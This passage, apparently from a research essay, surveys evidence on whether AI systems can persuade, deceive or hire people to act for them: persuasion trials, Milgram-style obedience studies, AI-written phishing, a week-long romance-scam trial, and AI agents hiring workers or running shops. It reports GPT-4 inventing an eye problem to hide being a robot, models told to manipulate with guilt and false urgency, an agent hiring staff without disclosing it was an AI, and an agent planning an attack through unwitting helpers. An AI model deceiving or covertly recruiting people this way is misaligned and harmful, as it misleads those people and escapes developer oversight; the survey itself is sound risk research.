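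Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a model or instruction changed people's opinions and how many signatures it got. They compared only 15 combinations in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Stronger evidence that the effects differ is that giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing their opinion but the worst of eight ways of getting them to sign, with an effect of 16.2 pp. Asking them to plan when and how they would sign worked better, and a mixture of all the strategies had an effect of 23.7 pp.

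Opinions also changed most among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased most among those who already had. A system looking for helpers may therefore do better to find people who already partly want to do the task, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans, than to persuade people who don't.

In the fourth experiment of the debaters study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to that charity. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. It raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More of the AI's listeners donated, and those who did gave more. This experiment did not repeat the speed limit, so it is unclear whether the AI's lead also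 came from the volume of information.

Other experiments had weaker results. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read cards that argued for the same side, which is harder to beat than a neutral chat. Results depended on the subject:

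- On investments, the AI changed more minds than the cards did, and got more people to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen.
- On public policy, it changed more minds and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but made no detectable difference to donations.
- On food supplements, it made no detectable difference to what people did. One version was even worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already held.

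Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether manipulation helps. They told one version of the AI to use techniques such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and gave another version the same goal without that instruction. In the policy conversations, such techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. In most comparisons, however, the two versions were equally successful, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful. Manipulation may therefore add little when an AI system is asking for a small favour.

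*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on behaviour. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a charity. On average, they planned to give £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, differences small enough to be chance. They nevertheless rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The stakes were higher than £1, but the important difference is probably that nobody had told the AI to persuade. Asked directly, it would have given away the whole £97, but in conversation it mostly went along with what people already wanted. This suggests that people can trust a system a great deal without being influenced by it when it has no aim of its own to pursue.

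In two studies of charity appeals reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, talking to an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading one message from it. But in a medical trial with 915 Americans, reported in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a chatbot was no better than one AI-written message at raising people's intention to take a screening test. The trial did not establish whether any of them took the test.

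None of these requests required much sacrifice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to testing whether AI can persuade people against their own interests. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz, while a persuader tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the wrong answer 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, compared with 35.4 per cent when a human did, even though the human persuaders were paid for succeeding. Each question had only two options, so some participants would have been wrong without any persuasion. The result is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI persuasion, but it doesn't refute it, because the prediction compared AI systems with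 trained humans and the human persuaders in this study had no training.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debaters study, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

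Some shorter studies found less fading. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that favoured either following moral rules or producing the best consequences. Both chatbots' effects on people's views were still present two weeks later, though the effect of the one that favoured rules had partly worn off. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), conversations that encouraged people to reflect on the limits of their knowledge had the same effect after 14 days as on the first day. Two weeks is short, though, and helping someone reflect is different from persuading them to support a policy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

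Fading doesn't matter for a single act such as signing a petition, because the signature stays. It matters much more for control of an organisation, where people would have to stay persuaded for months. Even the 1.9 percentage points could matter in a close election, but they would not help keep a particular accountant loyal.

A system could talk to the accountant every week, but it is unclear whether that would renew the effect or weaken it. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that people followed Claude's advice less as the questions went on, which did not happen with human persuaders. About half of Claude's advice was wrong, so people had good reason to follow it less. The politician's assistant in the earlier example was nearly always right, and nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a single lie from an AI adviser after a year of excellent advice.

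### What the participants had agreed to

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a study, and nearly all of the studies paid them. A system that writes to strangers has to get them to reply first. If only one stranger in 20 stayed for the whole conversation, a gain of 20 pp among those who stayed would mean one extra signature for every 100 people contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that, for mass persuasion, how many people a system reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Reaching people takes accounts, phone numbers and ways past spam filters, which skill in argument doesn't provide.

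The results are also averages. An average shift of 13 pp could mean that everybody moved by 13 points, or that about one person in eight moved by 100 and the rest didn't move at all. Both might be about equally useful to an election campaign, but a system that needs five committed helpers would find them only in the second case, where it would have more than enough. The AI systems' lead held in nearly all the groups of participants compared, such as those defined by age or politics, but such groups are much too large for their averages to show whether they include a rare person who would do almost anything a chatbot suggested.

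In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI also changed people's opinions, even when the AI had no instructions to persuade. However, the AI would lose much of its speed in speech, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. If the explanation drawn from the experiment with the slowed-down AI is right, a good human speaker should do better against it aloud than in writing.

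The biggest gap is in what people were asked to do. Nobody had to break a law, keep a secret or carry on for weeks. Signing a petition against nuclear weapons is legal, takes a minute and needs no secrecy. The site manager in the server room example has to sign a lease, deflect the landlord's questions and not look too closely into who employs him. Researchers can't ethically make many requests of that kind, though trials of phishing and scams come closer. The fact that a fifth more people signed a petition doesn't mean that a fifth of people would agree to such a request.

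The AI systems in these experiments also only induced participants to act, which is one of the seven steps in a plan that works through people. The researchers chose the tasks, recruited the participants, paid them and checked who had signed.

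## Trials of social engineering and obedience

Psychologists have long studied how readily people act against their conscience on a stranger's instructions. Their results give a baseline for what a person of ordinary ability can get others to do.

### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men, aged 20 to 50, for what he said was a memory study at Yale University. Each man played a "teacher", and an actor in the next room played a "learner" who had to remember pairs of words. Every time the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to give him an electric shock, 15 volts stronger than the last. The machine had 30 switches, going up to 450 volts, but gave no real shocks. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering.

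If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue". He had no way to punish anyone, and the men could keep their payment whatever they did. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65 per cent) went all the way to 450. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted had predicted that about one person in a thousand would do so.

Milgram then varied the situation, usually with a new group of 20 or 40 people.

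| Situation | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch and the participant only assists | 93% |
| Original version | 65% |
| A shabby office building instead of Yale | 48% |
| The learner sits in the same room | 40% |
| The experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
| An ordinary man, not the experimenter, suggests the stronger shocks | 20% |
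| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0% |

An AI system that can only send messages is roughly in the position of Milgram's experimenter when he left the room and gave orders by telephone. Obedience fell by about two thirds, and he lost track of what the rest of the participants were doing. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were following instructions, which is an example of the principal-agent problem. However, nearly all participants stayed to the end when someone else pressed the switch. This weakens the hope that people with a small part in a harmful plan will refuse to carry it out.

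Later researchers have questioned what the 65 per cent means. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only slightly more than half of the participants said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and a 2020 analysis of his records by Gina Perry and colleagues found that those who believed this were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the participants identified with the experimenter and wanted to help science, rather than submitting blindly. If so, people are most likely to obey when they already share the aims of the person in authority, much as the AI systems in the petition experiment got the most signatures from existing supporters.

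Milgram's procedure also raises ethical objections, which is why nobody has repeated it in full recently. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) notes that Milgram repeatedly insisted he had debriefed everyone, but Perry's work in his archive suggests that many participants went home thinking they had hurt someone. Modern versions therefore stop early. Jerry Burger (2009) ended his at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. At that point 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed all of the first ten switches. Burger's recordings also offer some support for Haslam and Reicher. Nobody continued after hearing the fourth phrase, "You have no other choice, you must go on", which was the only one of the four that was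 plainly an order.

### Orders by telephone

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes obey a stranger over the telephone. In a study reported in 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues phoned 22 hospital nurses, posing as a doctor none of them knew, and asked each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade this, but 21 of the 22 set out to do it before an observer stopped them. When other researchers tried something similar in 1977, only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to comply. The caller's authority was much the same, but these nurses knew the drug well enough to judge the request and could talk to colleagues about it.

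In a much worse series of hoaxes in the United States, a man who claimed to be a police officer rang restaurants and grocery shops, mostly in small towns, and told managers to strip-search an employee whom he accused of a crime. The calls began in 1994 and continued for at least ten years, with more than 70 reported across 30 states. In 2004 the assistant manager of a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, held an 18-year-old employee in an office for about three hours on a caller's orders. The caller had the assistant manager bring in her fiancé to stand guard, and he sexually assaulted the young woman on the caller's instructions. The ordeal ended after another employee refused to take part. The assistant manager then rang her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that she had been asleep. The calls stopped after police arrested a man for the Kentucky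 call, but a jury acquitted him.

The caller needed to know little more than how police officers talk and that a restaurant manager answers to somebody higher up. He gave only a vague description of the supposed thief and let the manager decide whom it fitted. The calls took more skill than knowledge, since he had to answer doubts as they came up, deal with several people in turn, and keep this up for hours without seeing the room. This required quick, flexible conversation but not superior intelligence, and he had to discuss only one subject, in a kind of workplace he could get to know through practice. A current language model with a synthetic voice could probably do much of this, so the hoaxes suggest that a fairly narrow system could seriously harm one person.

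These cases are weaker evidence about larger effects. We don't know how many managers hung up, because people rarely report a call that came to nothing. Even in the Kentucky case, some employees refused to obey the caller, and he lost his power once somebody checked his story with a single telephone call.

### Emails written by AI

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a link or giving away information. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Phishing suits experiments because researchers can send a harmless link and count the clicks. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT-4 drew more clicks than ordinary spam but clearly fewer than emails people had designed using research on why phishing works.

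A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly at universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. An AI tool looked up each person in its groups and wrote to them individually, and its emails got as many clicks as the human experts' email. A journal published the study in June 2026 with the same figures, which come from models that are now old. Each group had only about 25 people, so a 54 per cent click rate has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, so the AI's personalised emails were matching one that was not tailored to individuals.

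Two of the same researchers, Heiding and Lermen (2025), then tested older people, who lose large sums to online fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, they sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people clicked on a link. The study had no human-written emails for comparison.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these trials. The researchers wrote to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular anti-phishing training.

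| Trial | Participants | AI-written | Written by human experts | Ordinary or generic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% (56% with human corrections) | 54% | 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | 11% | not tested | not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% (by AI), 4.1% (by people) |

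In Braunschweig, the human writer had the same kinds of public information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each of 100 people. When both tailored their messages, the human's success rate was more than twice the AI's. But the AI wrote to 3,310 people and got 330 clicks, while the human got 24. Writing to all 3,310 would have taken the human about 386 hours, nearly ten working weeks, and the AI did it for roughly 150 dollars. A system that is clearly worse than a skilled person at each attempt can still achieve more in total.

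Personalisation may matter less than the table suggests. Many of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and such people seem to click less. When the researchers sent generic emails to small groups who did have public information online, between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent clicked, about 6 per cent on average. So some of the difference between 4 and 10 per cent probably comes from who received the emails.

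It is hard to say whether 10 per cent is too low or too high for the world outside. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, where some of the researchers work, points out that the staff had been trained and warned, and that the AI models were small ones running on local machines. Leading models are now far more capable. However, the university set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a real attacker can't arrange. None of these trials tested how many of the people who clicked a link would then have typed in a password or sent money.

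### A week of friendly messages

Romance scammers ask for much more than a click, and they spend weeks or months preparing their victims. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could do this preparation. Twenty-two volunteers, mainly from a university and its networks, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent installed it when the AI asked, and 18 per cent when the human asked.

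That is 10 people against 4, so chance could explain much of the gap. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and one may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. The result for trust is somewhat stronger, because volunteers rated the AI higher on several standard scales and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. The AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but it recovered with a simple excuse. A cover story seems to need less consistency than one might expect, at least for a week and with someone who enjoys the conversation.

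Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one company of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff only followed scripts to find victims and win their trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money, because that stage requires improvisation and an error could waste weeks of work. They also ran the fake investment sites and laundered the proceeds. Every insider interviewed since mid-2024 said that staff used ChatGPT daily, but none described an AI system that ran a scam from start to finish.

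This division of labour bears on the breadth question. Most of the work of a large criminal enterprise is narrow enough for people with a script, and probably for a chatbot, to do. But the friendly conversations would earn nothing without a small group with broader skills to choose the targets, handle the difficult moments and deal with the money.

### Losses that victims connect with AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), there were 22,364 of them, with losses of 893 million dollars, or roughly 40,000 dollars per complaint. These losses were about 4 per cent of the nearly 21 billion dollars that victims reported losing in total.

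These numbers are a weak guide to what AI did. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* says they come from complaints that "contained references to" AI, so they depend on what victims noticed or suspected. Someone who spent three months exchanging messages with a chatbot may still think it was a person. The FBI says the true total could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The count could also overstate AI's role, because a victim may blame AI for a fraud that people carried out themselves, and many of these frauds would have worked without it. The FBI linked AI to 632 million of the 8.6 billion dollars that victims lost to investment scams in 2025, and such scams were common before chatbots existed.

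The figures show that many people give substantial sums to strangers who contact them online. The losses come from crimes in which people used AI as a tool, so they aren't evidence of AI systems choosing victims for their own purposes.

### Obeying a machine

In the phishing and romance trials, people thought they were dealing with a human. An AI system that couldn't or wouldn't hide what it was might have less success.

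Experiments on whether people obey robots have had mixed results. Konrad Maj, Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński (2023) repeated the shortened Polish version of Milgram's experiment with a humanoid robot as the experimenter. Ninety per cent of the participants pressed all ten switches, the same share as with a human. In a Canadian study, Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) gave participants the extremely boring task of renaming computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When told to continue, 86 per cent kept going for a human experimenter, but 46 per cent did so for a small robot. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just seen it lose its way.

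These studies were small, and a robot in a university laboratory gets some authority from the university. Participants know that researchers put it there and presumably assume that someone has made sure nothing terrible will happen. A message from an unknown AI system has no institution behind it, so people may obey it at much lower rates.

Research on advice from a language model bears more directly on the argument about modest systems. Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2024) had people roll a die in private and report the result, paying them more for higher numbers, so they could lie for money without being caught. Before reporting, some of them read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written by people or by GPT-J, a small language model from 2021. Advice to be dishonest increased lying whether a person or GPT-J had written it, while advice to be honest had no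 clear effect. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference.

So a very modest system can make people less honest, even when they know what it is. The result is less surprising because the advice gave people an excuse to do something that was already in their interest. It is poor evidence that people would act against their own interests, or hurt someone, on a machine's advice.

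### Whether people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than this kind of evidence suggests. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), describes "open vigilance", his term for how people use many cues to guard against harmful beliefs while staying open to changing their minds for good reasons. He bases this partly on evolution, reasoning that if listening to others had usually left our ancestors worse off, they would have stopped listening, and communication could not have lasted. He also re-examines famous cases, and Harkness (2020) reports in her review that he concludes most Germans were not won over by Hitler's speeches or by Nazi propaganda. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that misinformation was barely a problem and was unlikely to become one soon.

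Much of the evidence in this section supports his view. In Braunschweig, about nine people in ten ignored an email that an AI had written specially for them, and three in four ignored the human expert's. The higher rates of compliance were for acts that involved little effort or risk. A student who has agreed to receive targeted emails isn't being very foolish when she clicks on an offer of research work in her own field. People also seem to be more vigilant when they can check, as the second group of nurses could.

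But the evolutionary argument implies only that listening has to pay off on average, which is compatible with a few people losing everything they own. It also applies better to beliefs than to obedience. Many of Milgram's participants thought they were hurting someone, said so, and continued anyway. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are vigilant but doubts Mercier's further claim that this makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful. The fraud losses give some support to that doubt.

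Both sides can be right about the rates, because a fraudster needs only a few gullible people, and it doesn't matter which few. In 2012 the computer scientist Cormac Herley used this to explain why some scam emails tell ridiculous stories. Sensible readers delete them at once, so the scammer spends his time only on the people most likely to pay. The romance scammers do the same when they drop anyone who asks too many questions. An AI system that could keep up these conversations almost for free would have less reason to be selective, and might get money from people human scammers now consider a waste of time.

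A plan that needs particular people can't work like this. If it requires five named officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being deceived, all five will be deceived about once in 100,000 attempts. Trying again helps only a little, because an official who has spotted one false message will check the next more carefully. The system may also have to keep each of them deceived for months. Romance scammers do this to some victims, but only those they have selected as susceptible.

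Many plans fall in between. To get into a company's network, an attacker may need a password from any one of several thousand employees, so 10 per cent is far more than enough. The server room in the earlier example needs a tenant and an electrician, but no specific tenant or electrician. Such plans need a certain kind of person, and their difficulty depends on how many such people there are. There are thousands of possible site managers, a few dozen people who can approve a large payment at a big firm, and only one minister of defence.

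People in important positions may also be harder to deceive than others. Czybik and colleagues divided the staff who received AI-written personalised emails into three groups, according to how much the AI had found out about them. In the group with the least information, 12.7 per cent clicked, compared with 6.3 per cent in the group with the most. This may be partly because the model made poor use of the longer profiles. But people with a large public presence are probably more senior on average, and they may be used to getting flattering invitations from strangers. A fraudster can write to their junior colleagues instead, but someone who needs the head of the department has to accept a lower chance of success.

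## AI agents that hire and manage people

Unlike a fraudster, an AI agent that hires strangers at ordinary wages can be a poor persuader, because it only has to find people who want the money. The same was true of the company in the server room example. But the agent has to do a manager's work, which is to decide what needs doing, pay for it and make sure that somebody does it properly. Since 2023, several AI agents have had real money to spend and real people to direct.

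### The GPT-4 test

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a safety test that became famous. The model had contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It told him that it had poor eyesight. VICE reported that GPT-4 had deceived a real person "in order to get what it wanted done". *The TaskRabbit example*, a transcript later published by ARC Evals, which ran the test, shows how much human help the model had.

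The researchers chose the task and prompted GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 couldn't use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described each page in text, and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

The model did the hiring well. It wrote a clear job description, offered 20 dollars, picked a worker from the list and answered his question about which email address to use. He had the account ready within about 15 minutes.

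When the model tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the image either. The researcher replaced this plan with a sentence saying that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot. He solved the puzzle, but the website produced another, and he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, so it invented the eye problem. He sent the second answer. The model gave him five stars and a 10 per cent tip before trying the answer, which had expired by the time the model used it. The researcher ended the test there, and the model never got into the account.

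People remember GPT-4's lie because nobody wrote it for the model. But the lie may not have made much difference, because the worker had already solved one puzzle and seemed happy to continue. The model had more trouble working out who could do the next step, and it paid before checking the work. ARC Evals says it allowed human help in order to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time, so the test didn't measure what GPT-4 could do alone.

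### A marketplace for agents

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. An agent connects through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. The agent can then search for people by place, skill and price, and post a task. The platform holds the payment until the hirer approves the worker's evidence that the job is done. The website therefore handles much of the work of finding and paying people, which are separate steps in a plan that people carry out.

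Many people signed up to work through RentAHuman. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, written in RentAHuman's first days, gives the platform's figures as more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports over 776,000 sign-ups, also by the platform's count. The homepage, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertises 787,000 profiles but gives no figure for completed tasks. Liteplo's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator claims 500,000 users and 20,000 dollars of monthly revenue after two weeks, or 4 cents per user per month.

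For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 of the site's active public listings on 20 February. The median pay was 25 dollars per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than 10 dollars. Although the site emphasized physical work, people could do more than nine in ten of the tasks remotely.

Ninety-nine of the listings (33 per cent) came through programmatic channels, meaning MCP or the programming interface, and the rest came through the website. Software almost certainly posted some of the 99. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and others reused the same text or asked workers to send their results to a computer program. But a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI agent was acting on its own, because a person can write a short script that posts tasks, or approve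 everything an agent does. The count of 99 could also be too low, since software can operate the website. After the first week, the programmatic share fell to 24 per cent, so some of the early programmatic listings may have come from people trying out a new service.

Few of the jobs went to anyone. A single listing can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 in total, of which 295 were filled. That is a fill rate of

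295 ÷ 12,049 ≈ 2.4%

Mehta and Deshkumar instead write in their text that 97.4 per cent of listings were filled or partly filled, but they got that figure by dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 listings. Another of their tables gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places.

A shortage of willing workers can't explain the low fill rate. The paper gives two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000, and even the lower one means a hundred applications for every filled place. Either the hirers were bad at choosing people and following up, or many hirers were never serious. The second explanation seems likely for a website in its first two weeks, so the fill rate is poor evidence of how well an AI agent could manage people if it tried.

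### What counted as abuse

The researchers each read all 303 listings and independently marked the ones that looked like a security risk. Their breakdown by type adds up to 35 listings, about 12 per cent of the total. In a later test of screening rules they count 51, about 17 per cent, and they don't explain the difference. One hirer wanted people to create email accounts in bulk for 12 to 15 dollars each. Another offered 60 dollars an hour for a software engineer to attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's name.

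Other listings in the count look harmless. An agent called Clawdia wanted someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Both researchers marked this as a security risk, presumably because an agent that can send a stranger to a particular person at a particular time could also do so to cause harm. Seven more listings came from an automated system that paid people to telephone a public library and confirm its opening hours. One of these told the worker to submit the result to an address that refers to whatever computer it is used on, so she would have sent the answer to her own machine. The researchers treat this as a sign of automation, which it probably is, and apparently nobody had checked the instruction.

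Abuse on this scale doesn't depend on AI. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that around 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace, involved abusive work such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. Some of it should be easy to block. Seven simple rules, such as flagging any listing that moves the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, caught all 51 abusive listings and wrongly flagged only one other. But the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling these listings, so the rules would do worse on new ones, especially once hirers learned to avoid the obvious words.

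Workers had little chance of finding out who employed them. The site labelled the hirer as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. One account used three different names. Workers could see the task but not its purpose, so they were unwitting helpers even when the purpose was innocent.

### Unpaid and unfinished work

One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page. He did the task and sent a screenshot as proof, but the hirer never accepted his application or paid him. The hirer got the work for free because applicants could do it before anyone owed them money. A hirer can get away with this on tiny tasks with many applicants, but it would be risky to treat a site manager with keys to the server room this way.

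Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, did no better when he offered his services to AI agents on RentAHuman. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he lowered his rate to 5 dollars an hour and still no agent contacted him, so he began applying for jobs himself. He applied for one that paid 10 dollars to listen to a podcast and post about it, but got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him 110 dollars to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, which put him off. Software can send a tenth message as easily as the first, but a manager has to notice when the messages are making things worse. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), which reprints his own account, he earned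 nothing.

People have completed some tasks, but payment could still go wrong. In March 2026 a content creator, Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for a bot called Klawfman, which had offered $270. He complained that he had worked for two days and not been paid. The bot's operators said they had sent the money and suggested the platform might be at fault. Futurism's *Liberation Day* adds that none of the episode was strictly automated. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* raises similar doubts about the site as a whole, because people often seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks that agents had supposedly thought of.

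### Agents in charge of shops

Running a business is a better test of management than posting an errand, because mistakes add up. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and shelves at its request and played the part of its wholesaler.

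Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but bad at making money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. It offered one to all Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it started again within days.

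At the end of March, the agent began to claim that it was a person. It promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees told it that this was impossible, it sent alarmed emails to the company's security staff. It recovered after wrongly concluding that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke. The shop lost money over the month.

The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. It was run by newer Claude models with better records of stock and costs, and it mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because it granted customers' requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. When someone reported shoplifting,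 Claudius offered him a job as a security guard at 10 dollars an hour, below California's minimum wage.

*The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom. Journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all of its inventory, partly by showing it forged documents from a board of directors, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. In these trials, the agent needed to resist persuasion more than it needed to persuade people. A system that directs people with money must also be able to refuse them, because many will try to get the money without doing the work.

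In 2026 Andon Labs began putting AI agents in charge of businesses with hired staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, which chose what to sell, found painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two people. Luna didn't mention in the advertisements that the manager was an AI. Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the wages, so the staff didn't have to rely on Luna for their pay. Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm, where people made the coffee and served the customers. Mona ordered thousands of napkins and rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that weren't needed for anything on the menu. When it missed the bakery's deadline for ordering bread, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu for the day.

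The two businesses are the nearest real equivalents of the server room example. Both agents got ordinary people to do ordinary work for wages, which goes beyond what GPT-4 achieved in 2023. But Andon Labs supplied the capital, the lease and the legal identity, and it could step in at any time. A system acting against its developer's wishes would have to get all three elsewhere.

### An event with no budget

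The AI Village, a project run by the non-profit organisation Sage, lets several AI agents work together while the public watches. In 2025, four of them had the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story, chose a park in San Francisco and publicised the event, and 23 people came. Larissa Schiavo volunteered to host, so the agents had someone there to greet the guests and keep the event going.

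Before the party, the agents had spent a lot of time on a budget that nobody had given them and a mailing list that didn't exist. They managed without money because people were curious about a party organised by AI. That curiosity is an unusual advantage that will presumably fade, and it wouldn't help an agent that had to hide that it was an AI.

### Who is responsible when nobody knows the plan

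Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks what the law could do if an agent hired people to help commit a crime. He compares such an agent to the planner in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only as much as they need to know. In one of his examples, an agent prepares a terrorist attack by having people run errands that are each legal, such as renting storage space, finding out where a sporting event will take place and buying tickets to it.

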